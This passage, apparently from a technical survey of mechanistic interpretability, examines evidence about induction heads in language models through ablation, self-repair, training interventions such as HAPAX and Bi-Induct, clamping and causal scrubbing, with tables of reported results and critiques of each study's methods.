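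None of the five heads (0.0, 0.7, 0.10, 1.3 and 11.0) is among those researchers usually name as induction heads in GPT-2 Small, such as 5.1, 5.5 and 6.9. The three in layer 0 can't be the second head of an induction circuit, because there is no layer before them. Huang doesn't claim that any of the five computes induction. The early heads may supply something that copying needs, or they may matter for nearly everything the model does, which would fit the arithmetic result. Zero ablation could also exaggerate their importance, and Huang did not try mean ablation.

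The usual induction heads did not rank highest, probably because the model has several of them and removing one leaves the others in place. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* reports that ablating the five heads with the highest induction scores together destroyed only part of the benefit from repetition, between 3.6% and 63.7% depending on the model. Ranking heads by ablating them one at a time is therefore a poor way to find induction heads.

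Like the standard induction score, Huang's copying task can't rule out fixed-offset heads, because the answer is always four tokens before the last word of the prompt.

### Induction heads and few-shot learning

In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova (2024) chose their heads by prefix-matching score before ablating them, which makes their comparison with random heads more informative. They studied few-shot learning, where the prompt contains several solved examples and then a new case. In their repetition task, sequences like "Q A Q A" are labeled "Foo" and random letters are labeled "Bar".

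They mean-ablated the top 1% of heads, which is about ten heads in Llama-3-8B, and compared this with ablating random heads from the same layers. They also ran a narrower test called attention knockout. This leaves a head in place but stops it from attending to the tokens that an induction head would look for, such as the labels that followed earlier colons. With ten examples in the prompt, Llama-3-8B had these accuracies:

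| Task | Full model | Top 1% ablated | Attention knockout in the same heads | Random heads ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 91.3% | 59.7% | 65.3% | 85.9% |
| Recursion | 91.5% | 67.9% | 68.7% | 86.5% |
| Centre-embedding | 80.4% | 53.0% | 56.5% | 74.6% |

The largest loss, 31.6 percentage points on repetition, brought the model most of the way down to the score expected from guessing, about 50%. Ablating random heads lowered its score by 5.4 points. The second model, InternLM2-20B, lost 14.7 points on the same task, compared with 1.2 for random heads. Crosbie and Shutova also found losses on ordinary language tasks. When Llama-3-8B had to judge whether sentences were subjective, the ablation removed 63.8% of the benefit of having examples in the prompt, and random ablation removed 11.8%.

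In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt reached nearly the opposite conclusion about induction heads. They compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To find function-vector heads, they took each head's average output on a task, inserted it into prompts with shuffled example labels, and measured how far this restored the correct answer.

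The top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score had no heads in common in seven models, and overlapped by 5% to 15% in the other five. But function-vector heads typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and induction heads ranked similarly high on the function-vector score. Ablating a large number of high-scoring induction heads will therefore remove some function-vector heads as well.

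Yin and Steinhardt's control was to exclude the top 2% of one kind while ablating the other. In the seven models without overlap, this makes no difference when they ablate only the top 2% of induction heads. It matters as they go further down the list, up to 20% of all heads. They measured accuracy on 19 language tasks, with ten examples in each prompt:

| Heads ablated | Effect on few-shot accuracy |
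|---|---|
| Top induction heads, no exclusion | Larger loss than for random heads |
| Top function-vector heads, no exclusion | Larger loss still, especially in bigger models |
| Induction heads, sparing the top function-vector heads | About the same as random heads in models above 1 billion parameters |
| Function-vector heads, sparing the top induction heads | Still a large loss |

The results were similar with zero ablation and with replacement by another head's output, so the choice of ablation doesn't explain them. They did depend on model size, however, and in the smallest model both kinds of head had similar effects.

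The conflict with Olsson and colleagues (2022) comes largely from what each group measured. Olsson and colleagues used "in-context learning" to mean how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. When Yin and Steinhardt used this measure instead of few-shot accuracy, ablating induction heads did more harm than ablating function-vector heads in models with more than 345 million parameters. The gap narrowed as the models grew.

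The conflict with Crosbie and Shutova is harder to resolve. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that some of the heads in earlier ablations were acting as function-vector heads. Attention knockout may not rule this out. It blocks only the induction pattern, but a head that gathers task information from the example labels would lose access to them too, so knockout could also disable a function-vector head.

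The choice of tasks may matter more. With arbitrary labels and letter patterns, a model has to rely mostly on the prompt. Models also relied much more on high-scoring heads when Song and colleagues replaced ordinary names and labels with arbitrary symbols. Many of Yin and Steinhardt's tasks, however, use a relation that the model may already know. Repeating the letter tasks without ablating the function-vector heads would help. For now, there is good evidence that high-scoring heads matter for abstract patterns, but much weaker evidence that they matter for few-shot learning in general.

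The evidence is stronger on purely synthetic sequences. *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models* (Saanum, Demircan and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen2.5 models on repeated chunks of random tokens. The same token could be followed by different tokens in different chunks, so the models had to use the surrounding context to predict the next one. Zero-ablating all the induction heads reduced the 0.5B and 1.5B models to chance, while the 3B model did much worse but stayed above chance. Ablating the same number of randomly chosen non-induction heads had little effect.

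### A head can lose its score and keep its job

All these ablations start from a list of high-scoring heads, so they can't reveal that a low-scoring head is also part of the circuit. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, found such heads by following three models with about a billion active parameters through training. Xu scored each head by its selectivity, the ratio of its attention on the induction target to its attention on other positions, and counted it as an induction head if the ratio was at least 50.

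The models learned to perform induction early, but the heads that passed the test kept changing. The first set of induction heads and the final set shared only about a third of their combined members. Some of the strongest early heads lost the pattern almost completely, so Xu ablated them at the end of training to find out whether the model still needed them. The table gives the change in accuracy on sequences where two random tokens, A and B, appear together once and A then appears again.

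| Head or group | Induction selectivity | Main pattern at the end | Change when ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, three early heads | Fell | Attends to the first token | +0.3 points |
| OLMoE, head 10.2 | Fell from 59 to 20 | Attends to the first token | −0.3 points |
| OLMoE, head 6.1 | Fell from 156 to 1 | Duplicate-token | −3.1 points |
| OLMoE, head 3.15 | Never above 1 | Duplicate-token | −3.2 points |

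The heads that came to attend mainly to the first token no longer mattered. But head 6.1 still did, even though it no longer scored as an induction head at all, and so did head 3.15, which had never looked like one. Removing random heads from the same layer as 3.15 lowered performance by only about 0.5 points.

Losses of around three points are large relative to the models' accuracy on these sequences, which was only 4% to 5% before ablation. Accuracy that low raises concerns about floor effects, so a null result would ordinarily mean little. However, ablating Pythia's final induction heads lowered accuracy by 3.8 points, so the test could detect a loss in that model. A greater limitation is that only OLMoE had induction heads that turned into duplicate-token heads, and Xu studied a single training run of it.

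Xu explains the result by treating duplicate detection as a step in induction. It is a step in pointer arithmetic, but the usual induction circuit relies on a previous-token head instead. The ablations fit the possibility that OLMoE uses pointer arithmetic but don't establish it, and the model's rotary attention makes it less likely. The duplicate-token heads might simply signal that the current token has appeared before, which could make the model more likely to copy. Deciding between these explanations would require finding out what the duplicate-token heads write and which later heads read it.

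### Self-repair

The opposite problem is that removing an important head can change little because other parts of the model make up for it, which researchers call self-repair. Rushing and Nanda measure self-repair by comparing the head's direct effect with the change in the correct token's logit when they ablate the head. The direct effect is what the head's output adds to that logit without passing through later layers.

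self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the correct logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up the other 0.3, which is called self-repair. Rushing and Nanda used resampling ablation on text like the training data and found self-repair in many of the later heads of Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama models. It was usually incomplete and varied a lot from token to token. Sometimes it overshot, so the model did better without the head.

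Some self-repair is just arithmetic. Before computing the logits, a model divides the residual stream by a measure of its size, a step called layer normalisation. Removing a head often makes the stream smaller, so dividing by its size magnifies everything that remains. If S is the size before the ablation and S′ the size after it, then with no other changes

change in the logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

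If the original logit is 15, the ratio is 1.02 and the head's direct effect was 0.5, the logit changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. The 2% change in scale hides more than half of the head's contribution, even though no other component behaves differently. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for roughly 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as a rough guide. Freezing the normalisation at its original scale during the ablation removes this part of the problem.

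When a component is ablated, other components can change what they write. The best-known case is indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small, where three name-mover heads copy the correct name. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured the logit margin between the correct name and the wrong one. Removing all three heads lowered the margin only from 2.57 to 2.29, while eight previously identified backup heads increased their combined direct contribution from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the three name movers and the eight backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

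Someone who ablated only the three name movers, or only the backups, might conclude that the model hardly uses the heads they ablated. Gong and colleagues control for this by ablating each remaining head twice, once in the intact model and once with the suspected main heads already removed. Ablating a backup should have a much larger effect the second time.

With the name movers removed, this method ranked a known backup above another randomly chosen head 94% of the time. The best standard method that used only the intact model did so 67% of the time. To check whether any similar damage would have the same effect, Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth and in the damage they caused. When they removed those sets instead, the figure fell to about 40%, no better than chance. They also froze the backups at their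 original outputs while removing the name movers, and the margin fell by a further 0.57. This is convincing evidence that the backups do part of the repair.

The method is less well established elsewhere. Its rankings agreed with directly measured repair in 11 of 12 tests, which included induction and duplicate-token heads, but the average correlation was only 0.12.

Ahmad and colleagues question whether backups switch on at all. They asked four language models to judge statements true or false and varied the strength of an internal signal that carried much of the verdict. Across the natural range of the signal, the contribution of most of the later components they studied followed a straight line:

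contribution = baseline + slope × dose

A component with a baseline of 0 and a slope of −2 pushes against the correct verdict by 2 in the intact model, where the dose is 1. At a dose of 0 it contributes nothing, and if the signal is reversed, it supports the correct verdict by 2. The component follows the same rule throughout, even though the change looks like repair. Of the 81 components Ahmad and colleagues studied, 52 had reliably negative slopes and 16 had reliably positive ones. We can't infer from this sample how common such components are, because the researchers had selected components linked to words for truth and falsehood.

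They also tested the name-mover circuit, where seven of the ten heads their intervention could reach followed the rule, all with negative slopes. Gong and colleagues' figures are compatible with this, since the backups as a group already contributed 0.57 before anyone removed the name movers. Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the response they examined to normalisation, far less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate. The two figures may not conflict, because reversing a signal doesn't have to shrink the residual stream.

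Whichever account is correct, a null ablation result doesn't show that a component was unused. This applies to Yin and Steinhardt's result too. When they ablated induction heads, they deliberately spared the top function-vector heads, many of which also have fairly high induction scores. Those heads could have done some of the copying that the ablated heads would have done. Ablating both kinds together wouldn't settle whether they did, because losing the function-vector heads alone would already lower accuracy.

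In Qwen2.5-1.5B, head 13.4 attends to the previous token, and head 14.3 in the next layer is an induction head. When Saanum and colleagues removed 13.4, 14.3 still attended mostly to tokens that had followed earlier copies of the current one, but it almost completely lost the ability to pick the token from the right context. If 14.3 had depended on 13.4 alone for its match, the removal should have destroyed its induction pattern. They conclude that 13.4 supplies wider context. That may be so, but another previous-token head could have supplied the basic match all along or compensated for the loss. One could look for such a head by removing 13.4 and then ablating the other early heads one at a time, to see which ones matter more to 14.3 than they did before.

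## Changing training to raise or suppress a score

Ablation removes a head from a finished network, where other heads may compensate. Researchers can also change how a network trains so that more or fewer high-scoring heads form. If a score marks the mechanism behind an ability, raising the score during training should improve the ability, and suppressing the score should weaken or delay it.

If the score rises but the ability doesn't improve, then more of what the score measures isn't enough to improve the ability. If the network still learns the ability when the score falls, it doesn't need much of what the score measures. Either conclusion can be wrong, because changing the data or the architecture also changes many other things, which may affect the ability independently of the score.

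### A jump early in training

The idea that induction heads drive in-context learning came partly from watching models train. Olsson and colleagues tracked a simple measure:

in-context learning score = loss at the 500th token − loss at the 50th token, averaged over many texts

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token, so a model that benefits from more context has a negative score. People usually quote the score's absolute value, which was less than 0.15 nats early in training and then jumped suddenly to about 0.4. Since e^0.4 is about 1.5, such a model typically gives the correct 500th token about 1.5 times the probability that it gives the correct 50th.

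The jump came between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens in models with more than one layer, and heads with high prefix-matching scores formed in the same window. On the opening of *Harry Potter*, the models became better at finishing "Dursleys". They also became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. An induction head should cause this mistake, so the mistake is better evidence of the heads' role than the timing alone.

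But something else could have caused both changes. Olsson and colleagues suggest that models might learn at this point to combine heads in different layers, which would allow induction heads and many other mechanisms to form together. They also had only 15 checkpoints for each large model, so changes that happened at different times could easily seem simultaneous. The models weren't fully independent either, because Olsson and colleagues trained them all on the same tokens in the same order, except in the experiments that varied the dataset.

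### Smeared keys

To go beyond timing, they changed the architecture so that induction heads could form more easily. With "smeared keys", each head mixes the key at each position with the one before it:

new keyⱼ = s · keyⱼ + (1 − s) · keyⱼ₋₁

The head learns the number s, which lies between 0 and 1. In the notation used earlier for a head's attention score, a first-layer head now computes

score(i, j) = s · (xᵢ · M xⱼ) + (1 − s) · (xᵢ · M xⱼ₋₁)

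The last term compares the current token with the token before position j. A head with a small s and an M that pairs each token with itself can therefore find, in one layer, the token that followed an earlier match.

With smeared keys, one-layer models made the jump, which they normally never do, and models with two or more layers made it earlier than usual. This is good evidence that learning to combine layers did not cause the jump, at least in the one-layer models, which have no layers to combine. It is weaker evidence that induction heads in particular caused it, because smeared keys help any mechanism that depends on the previous token.

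A one-layer model with smeared keys has no previous-token head, but it can still match prefixes and copy. Its heads can therefore qualify as behavioural induction heads without being part of the two-head induction circuit. The experiment supports a link between in-context learning and prefix matching, regardless of how a model does the matching.

The causal evidence for small attention-only models is that ablating their induction heads removed almost all in-context learning. Small models with MLPs also lost in-context learning, but a head's output can interact with the MLPs, so it is hard to tell how much of the loss to attribute to the head itself. Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for their full-scale models and relied mainly on timing and examples of individual heads. They rated the smeared-key evidence for these models as weak.

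The in-context learning score can also mislead, because it is a difference between two losses and can improve while the model gets worse. Olsson and colleagues found that ablating most of the other heads raised the score. They attribute this to damage to ordinary prediction, which leaves more tokens for which copying from the context makes a difference.

### Giving more weight to repeated text

Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, showed that training data can control the prefix-matching score quite directly. They estimated how strongly each training token affected each attention head in a two-layer attention-only model with 3 million parameters. One pattern in these estimates corresponded mainly to repeated phrases, such as the second and later appearances of a rare biological term. They then retrained the model with the loss weight of those tokens multiplied by zero, one, two or four,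 training four models for each weight.

At zero weight, induction heads hardly formed. At two and four times the normal weight, they formed sooner and scored higher. Models trained normally usually had one induction head, sometimes two, while those at four times the weight often had three. Previous-token scores followed a similar pattern, as one would expect if the models were using the usual induction circuit.

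These experiments show that researchers can raise or lower the score, but not what happens to few-shot learning, which a model this small could hardly do.

### Adding text for the model to copy

Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tested whether more induction activity improves few-shot learning. Their method, Bi-Induct, adds short copying exercises to ordinary training text. Each exercise is a string of 20 random tokens, a space, and the same string again. A second version repeats the string in reverse, so A B C is followed by C B A, and a third chooses between the two directions at random. At the start of training, each natural text had a 50% chance of coming with an exercise, and this chance fell steadily to zero by the end.

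They trained models of 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters. At each size, every version used the same amount of computation, so models trained on exercises received a smaller amount of natural text. They then tested the models on 14 standard benchmarks and on 19 simple tasks, such as capitalising a word or choosing the first item in a list, with ten solved examples in each prompt.

The benchmark averages hardly differed. At 1 billion parameters they ranged from 23.6% to 24.3%, with the natural-text model at 24.2%. This isn't very informative, because models this small do little better than guessing on many of the benchmarks. The simple tasks separated the largest models more clearly:

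| Training text | 0.13B | 0.5B | 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural text only | 5.3% | 9.6% | 20.0% |
| With forward copying | 4.1% | 7.8% | 15.2% |
| With reversed copying | 3.8% | 8.4% | 14.7% |
| With both | 5.2% | 10.4% | 14.9% |

In the two smaller sizes, the exercises increased induction activity. It also appeared about two or three layers closer to the input, which Sabry and Belz call "earlier". They measured only finished models, so this doesn't show that the heads formed sooner in training. In the models trained on both directions, the number of selected heads with a positive induction score rose from 3 to 5 at 0.13B and from 7 to 8 at 0.5B. Few-shot accuracy did not consistently improve.

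The 1B results are harder to interpret because the forward-copying exercises didn't raise the induction score. The natural-text model had earlier and higher peaks in the score, and 12 of its selected heads had positive scores, compared with 6 in the model trained on forward copying. The natural-text model also had better few-shot accuracy, as one would expect if the score did track the ability. The best evidence that raising the score doesn't help therefore comes from the smaller models, where the score rose only modestly and accuracy was at most about 10%.

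More exercises also did not always produce more induction heads. At 0.13B parameters, the natural-text model had two heads with scores above 0.5. Models trained with forward copying had three when the initial chance of an exercise was 25% or 50%, but one when it was 100%.

The reversed exercises barely changed the researchers' "anti-induction" score, which never exceeded about 0.04. This score measures attention from a repeated token to its earlier copy, so it is the same as the duplicate-token score. It would detect a head that attends to the earlier copy and retrieves the preceding token, which a previous-token head has stored there, but it would miss a head that uses pointer arithmetic to attend directly to the preceding token. None of the study's main measures tests whether the models could continue a reversed string.

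### Which models depend on their induction heads

Sabry and Belz also ablated the highest-scoring induction heads and, separately, the same number of random heads in each layer. The table gives the relative change in accuracy on the simple tasks:

| Size | Natural text: induction heads | Natural text: random heads | Forward copying: induction heads | Forward copying: random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
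| 0.13B | −22.6% | +17.0% | −4.9% | +7.3% |
| 0.5B | −14.6% | −4.2% | −10.3% | +3.8% |
| 1B | −19.5% | −4.0% | −14.5% | −2.6% |

The natural-text models lost the most at every size. Sabry and Belz conclude that training on natural text produces a few induction heads that the model depends on, whereas training on copying exercises produces more scattered activity, with spare heads that can take over. They call a mechanism "load-bearing" if the model needs it for the task.

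The distinction is useful, but the ablations don't establish it firmly. At 0.13B, accuracy started at 5.3%, so the 17.0% gain from removing random heads is only 0.9 percentage points, and the 22.6% loss is only 1.2 points. The gain is about the size of the variation that Sabry and Belz report for that result, so it may well be noise. Olsson and colleagues' explanation for improvements after ablation doesn't apply here, since these tasks are scored by accuracy rather than by a difference between two losses.

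A simpler explanation for the gap at 1B is that the ablation may have hurt the natural-text model more because it removed twice as many heads with any induction activity. The researchers describe the ablated heads as the top 2% in each layer, but they always took at least one per layer. With 24 heads in each of 30 layers, this comes to 30 heads, or about 4% of the total. Of those 30, 12 had a positive induction score in the natural-text model and only 6 did in the forward-copying model. Removing equal numbers of heads above a fixed score would be a fairer comparison.

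The advantage of natural text doesn't seem to depend mainly on these heads either. A relative loss of 19.5% lowers the natural-text model's score from 20.0% to about 16.1%, which is still slightly above the 15.2% that the forward-copying model scored with all its heads intact.

A more likely reason for the advantage is that the natural-text models were better language models. Perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss, measures how uncertain a model is about the next token:

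| Training text | 0.13B | 0.5B | 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural text only | 21.8 | 16.0 | 14.1 |
| With forward copying | 25.8 | 17.9 | 14.9 |

Sabry and Belz acknowledge that losing natural text may explain part of their results. They chose not to pack exercises into the same sequences as natural text, which would have saved computation, so each exercise may have displaced about one full-length text. In a preliminary test at 0.13B, exercises built from 5 tokens and from 500 tokens raised perplexity almost equally, from 21.8 to 23.8 and 24.0 respectively. If the increase depended on the number of tokens in the exercises, the longer ones should have raised perplexity far more.

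The reversed exercises are a partial control, because they replace as much natural text as the forward ones. Forward copying did slightly better than reversed copying at 0.13B and 1B and slightly worse at 0.5B, so there is no sign that forward copying in particular helped. A better control would use random tokens with no repetition.

### Removing the reward for copying

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tried the opposite intervention. Their method is called HAPAX, after the Greek term for a word that occurs only once in a text. It leaves the training text unchanged but omits the loss on any token that induction could predict. If xⱼ is the token at position j, the rule is:

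omit the loss at j if the pair (xⱼ₋₁, xⱼ) has already appeared in the same context

For example, when "the cat" appears a second time, the second "cat" doesn't count towards the loss. The second "the" still counts, unless the word before it also came before "the" earlier. The model still receives the excluded tokens as input.

They trained models of about 1 billion parameters on 41.7 billion tokens from the Pile, a large text dataset. The rule removed 31.7% of positions from the loss. A stricter version, which also covered pairs of similar tokens such as "National" with and without a leading space, removed 52.5% of positions.

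HAPAX penalizes copying as well as making it unnecessary. At every position that still counts toward the loss, the correct token has never followed the current token earlier in the context. Copying what came after an earlier occurrence of the current token is therefore always wrong there, so the model can reduce its loss by learning to avoid such copying.

The intervention worked, though not completely. To check whether losing so many training positions was enough to harm copying, Şahin and colleagues trained a control model that omitted the same number of positions at random. After 5,000 training steps, accuracy at continuing repeated random tokens was:

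| Training | Copying accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.7% |
| Random positions omitted | 93.5% |
| HAPAX | 13.3% |

This matched control shows that the choice of positions caused the fall. By the end of training, at 19,900 steps, HAPAX accuracy was 66% below the ordinary model's, which suggests that some copying had come back. The stricter version's accuracy was 89% below the ordinary model's.

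Prefix-matching scores fell as well. In the ordinary model, 12 of the 128 heads scored above 0.8 at some point in training, compared with one in the HAPAX model. Some of the remaining heads had also changed function. Six of the HAPAX model's ten highest-scoring heads lowered the probability of the token they attended to, compared with two of the top ten in the ordinary model. Such heads could help the HAPAX model rule out a repeated continuation.

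The leftover scores may also come partly from the heads' random starting weights. Şahin and colleagues took fourth-layer output containing previous-token information from a partly trained model and inserted it into an untrained one. The highest prefix-matching score in the untrained model's later layers rose from 0.076 to 0.122. Two of the three heads that eventually scored highest under HAPAX also responded in this test.

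### What survived without the copying

The main question was whether HAPAX models could still do abstractive in-context learning, in which the model can't simply extract the answer from the prompt. For example, a prompt might list countries with their capitals and end with "Egypt", where the answer is "Cairo". Şahin and colleagues tested 34 such tasks with five examples per prompt.

Sometimes the right answer appears among the examples by chance, especially if a task has only a few possible answers, so they ran a second test that excluded any example with the same answer as the question.

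| Type of task | Ordinary model, standard test | HAPAX, standard test | Ordinary model, answer excluded | HAPAX, answer excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic | 30.3% | 39.8% | 30.3% | 39.9% |
| Translation | 4.3% | 6.1% | 4.3% | 6.1% |
| Knowledge | 18.1% | 18.8% | 12.4% | 21.4% |
| Algorithmic | 28.6% | 27.3% | 25.7% | 31.7% |
| Sentence-level | 39.2% | 9.4% | 4.7% | 18.1% |
| All 34 tasks | 20.6% | 19.5% | 15.1% | 22.1% |

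The overall averages are close on the standard test, and HAPAX is well ahead when the answer is excluded from the examples. However, the standard test favours a model that copies answers from the examples, while excluding the answer favours one that has learned not to copy, because copying from the examples is then always wrong. This would explain why HAPAX did better on the sentence-level tasks after the researchers removed helpful examples.

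The linguistic and translation tasks give a fairer comparison. Their scores hardly change between the two tests, so repeated answers can't have mattered much. HAPAX was ahead on both. Translation accuracy was very low for both models, but the linguistic results are good evidence that abstractive in-context learning survived. With the answer excluded, this ability also emerged at about the same time as in the ordinary model. Function-vector heads still formed and mattered for these tasks. Suppression did hurt extractive tasks, where the model has to find the answer in the prompt. HAPAX did worse on all but one of the extractive tasks with a significant difference.

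The experiment also clarifies what the in-context learning score measures. The ordinary model's score improved suddenly during training, as Olsson and colleagues had found, while the HAPAX model's got worse. Şahin and colleagues then recalculated the score using only texts where induction could predict neither the 50th nor the 500th token. The ordinary model's sudden jump disappeared, and its score no longer differed significantly from the HAPAX model's. So the original score mostly reflects copying. It jumps alongside prefix matching largely because both measure copying, which is little evidence about other kinds of in-context learning.

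HAPAX is limited evidence about ordinary models, because a network that can't benefit from copying may learn abstractive tasks another way, even if ordinary networks build on induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt found heads that began with high induction scores and later became function-vector heads. HAPAX makes it unlikely that this transition is essential, but ordinary models may still go through it.

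The HAPAX models also retained some ability to copy, so the experiment can't rule out that a small amount of induction is enough. The stricter version partly addresses this. Of the 24 tasks with a significant difference on the standard test, it beat the ordinary model on only 7, but with the answer excluded it won on 16 of 26. Its heavier masking may have removed training that was useful for reasons unrelated to copying, so the lower standard scores are hard to interpret.

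The main comparison uses one training run of each kind. Two more runs with different random seeds and a pair of 2.8-billion-parameter models gave similar results. The control with random omissions stopped at 5,000 steps, so it covers the period when copying normally emerges but not the final results on abstractive tasks.

### Holding part of the circuit fixed

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) intervened on individual steps of the circuit rather than changing the data, which affects the whole network. Their method, called clamping, sets chosen activations throughout training to the values a finished circuit would produce, while the rest of the network learns as usual. If supplying one step this way makes the circuit form much sooner, learning that step was part of what delayed it.

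The experiment used the same kind of two-layer model and handwritten-character task as the group's 2025 experiments, but the labels changed at random from prompt to prompt, so the models couldn't answer from memory. At first they guessed between the two labels in the prompt and were right half the time. After a long plateau, their accuracy rose quickly to nearly 100% as induction heads formed.

A simple calculation shows why several parts that learn gradually can produce a sudden change. Suppose a network's output is a · b · c and the correct output is 1. With squared error, the push on a during training is proportional to

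(1 − abc) · bc

If all three numbers start at 0.1, this is about 0.01. If b and c are already 1, it is 0.9, or 90 times as large. Each part learns slowly until the others are in place, and then they all improve together.

Singh and colleagues found much the same pattern in the transformer:

| Steps supplied from the start | How the loss fell |
|---|---|
| None | Plateau, then a sudden fall lasting about 200,000 iterations |
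| Attention to the previous token | Similar to no help |
| Attention to the previous token and copying it forward | Sudden fall lasting about 75,000 iterations |
| Copying the label to the output | Short plateau, then a fall lasting about 50,000 iterations |
| Everything except matching in the second layer | Nearly smooth |
| Everything except copying the label to the output | Smooth |

They concluded that three parts have to develop together: the previous-token head, the matching in the induction head, and the copying of the label to the output. Researchers had mostly focused on the first two because copying seemed easy.

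Supplying a perfect previous-token attention pattern made little difference by itself. A head can attend to the previous token before it has learned to pass on anything useful, so a high previous-token score doesn't necessarily mean that a model is close to forming an induction circuit.

Clamping could also distinguish between two causes of the same delay. Induction heads formed later when the researchers used more classes of character or more labels, and the overall loss curves looked similar in both cases. When the researchers isolated the parts, they found that more classes slowed only the matching, while more labels slowed only the copying.

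The experiments also show how spare heads can hide a mechanism. Ablating the strongest induction head reduced accuracy only to about 98%, and ablating any other second-layer head did almost nothing. But with all the other second-layer heads switched off, the strongest head could still reach about 98%, and several weaker ones also did well. Testing heads alone in this way would help check whether Sabry and Belz's copying exercises produced spare heads. If they did, individual heads in those models should perform better alone than their ablation results suggest.

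The method clamps steps taken from the usual induction circuit, so its results show what delays a network that is learning that circuit. It wouldn't by itself reveal that a network was learning pointer arithmetic instead. Singh and colleagues also isolated the three parts for only one induction head in a very small model.

Longer contexts may also delay the emergence of an induction head. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) study a similarly simple task and prove that, in a modified transformer, training stays within 19 dimensions of the space of possible weights. In their experiments, three of these dimensions accounted for the emergence of an induction head, and the time this took grew with the square of the context length. The shared number isn't evidence that these three dimensions are the same as Singh and colleagues'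 three parts.

### Changing the mechanism while accuracy stays perfect

Changes to training can also affect which of two mechanisms a network learns when both earn a perfect score. Wang and Murfet studied this with small transformers that judge whether a string of brackets is properly nested. They excluded from the training data all strings that have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but in an invalid order, such as "))((", so a model could get every training example right either by checking the nesting or just by counting. Testing a model on the excluded strings shows which rule it learned, because a model that only counts accepts them.

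Wang and Murfet predicted which extra training examples would favour each rule. The prediction relied on a measure of how precisely a network's weights have to be set for a solution to work, since theory suggests that training favours solutions with more room for error. None of the added examples distinguished between the rules directly. They then trained 100 models on each set of data:

| Training data | Average accuracy on the omitted strings |
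|---|---|
| Original | 31.0% |
| With extra strings that are almost properly nested | 0.4% |
| With extra strings that have almost equal counts | 49.7% |

Adding almost-nested strings made all 100 models learn to count, as predicted. Adding strings with almost equal counts made more of the models learn nesting, which was also predicted, but not for the expected reason. These strings were supposed to make the counting solution harder to maintain. Wang and Murfet's measurements showed that they made both solutions easier to maintain, the nesting solution more than the counting one. They suggest that the theory, which describes very small changes to the data, may not hold for changes as large as theirs.

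## Testing each claimed step of a circuit

The clamping experiments tested the steps of the induction circuit while a network was learning them. Researchers can also test these steps after training. Ablating a whole head shows whether the output depends on it, but not what the head reads. The description of a circuit consists largely of claims about what each part reads, and any one of these claims could be false while the others are true.

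### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* introduced a way to test claims about each step of a circuit in 2022. Researchers write down what information each part of the network needs, then replace everything else with activations from other inputs. If they are right, the network should perform as well as before.

Suppose a small network receives three numbers. According to the hypothesis, part A checks whether the first number is above 3, part B checks whether the second is above 3, and part D combines the checks and answers "true" if either succeeds. The third number and a further part, C, don't matter. This allows two kinds of replacement:

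- **Equivalent activations.** The first number is above 3 in both (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4). When the network runs on one of these inputs, A's activation can therefore come from the other.
- **Irrelevant activations.** C's activation can come from any input. So can the second and third numbers where they enter A, because A should use only the first.

The second number affects B but not A, so the method gives each path through the network its own copy of the input. It then works backwards from the output and picks a random replacement wherever the hypothesis allows one.

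The survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) correctly classes causal scrubbing as a kind of ablation, since ablating one head amounts to testing the single claim that the head doesn't matter. But the survey misleadingly describes the method as making fewer interventions than others. A detailed hypothesis can allow many interventions at once, and Redwood's test of a network that checks brackets combined up to 51 different inputs in one run.

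The usual measure of success is

recovered loss = (baseline loss − loss after replacement) ÷ (baseline loss − original loss)

The score is 100% if the replacements do no harm on average and 0% if they leave the network no better than the baseline. It can also fall outside that range.

### The textbook account of induction

Redwood's researchers applied the method to an attention-only model with two layers of eight heads. They identified heads 1.5 and 1.6 as induction heads and 0.0 as a previous-token head from their attention patterns. They measured the loss on web text, only after tokens where induction tends to help. They did not require induction to give the right answer each time, so the test also covered how the model decides when to copy.

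The original loss was 0.160. Running both induction heads on an unrelated text, with the rest of the model left alone, raised it to 0.213. An account of these heads has to recover this difference of 0.053.

According to the textbook account, the values and queries both come straight from the token embeddings, without help from the first layer, and the keys come only from head 0.0, which always passes on the previous token. To test each of these three claims, the researchers fed the unrelated text into every path that the claim leaves out. This recovered 90% of the loss for values, 51% for queries and 79% for keys.

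Testing all three claims together recovered only 35%, which corresponds to a loss of about 0.194. The separate tests had lowered recovery by 10, 49 and 21 percentage points. Those drops add up to 80 points, which would leave 20%, so the errors partly overlap. Some of the researchers behind the 2022 paper on induction heads had predicted the figure roughly correctly.

The researchers then revised the account several times:

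| Account | Queries | Keys | Values | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Adds what first-layer heads usually pass on from the relevant token | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Lets queries and keys use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Lets four first-layer heads run normally | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Simplifies those four heads again | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
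| Adds exceptions for the previous-token head | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

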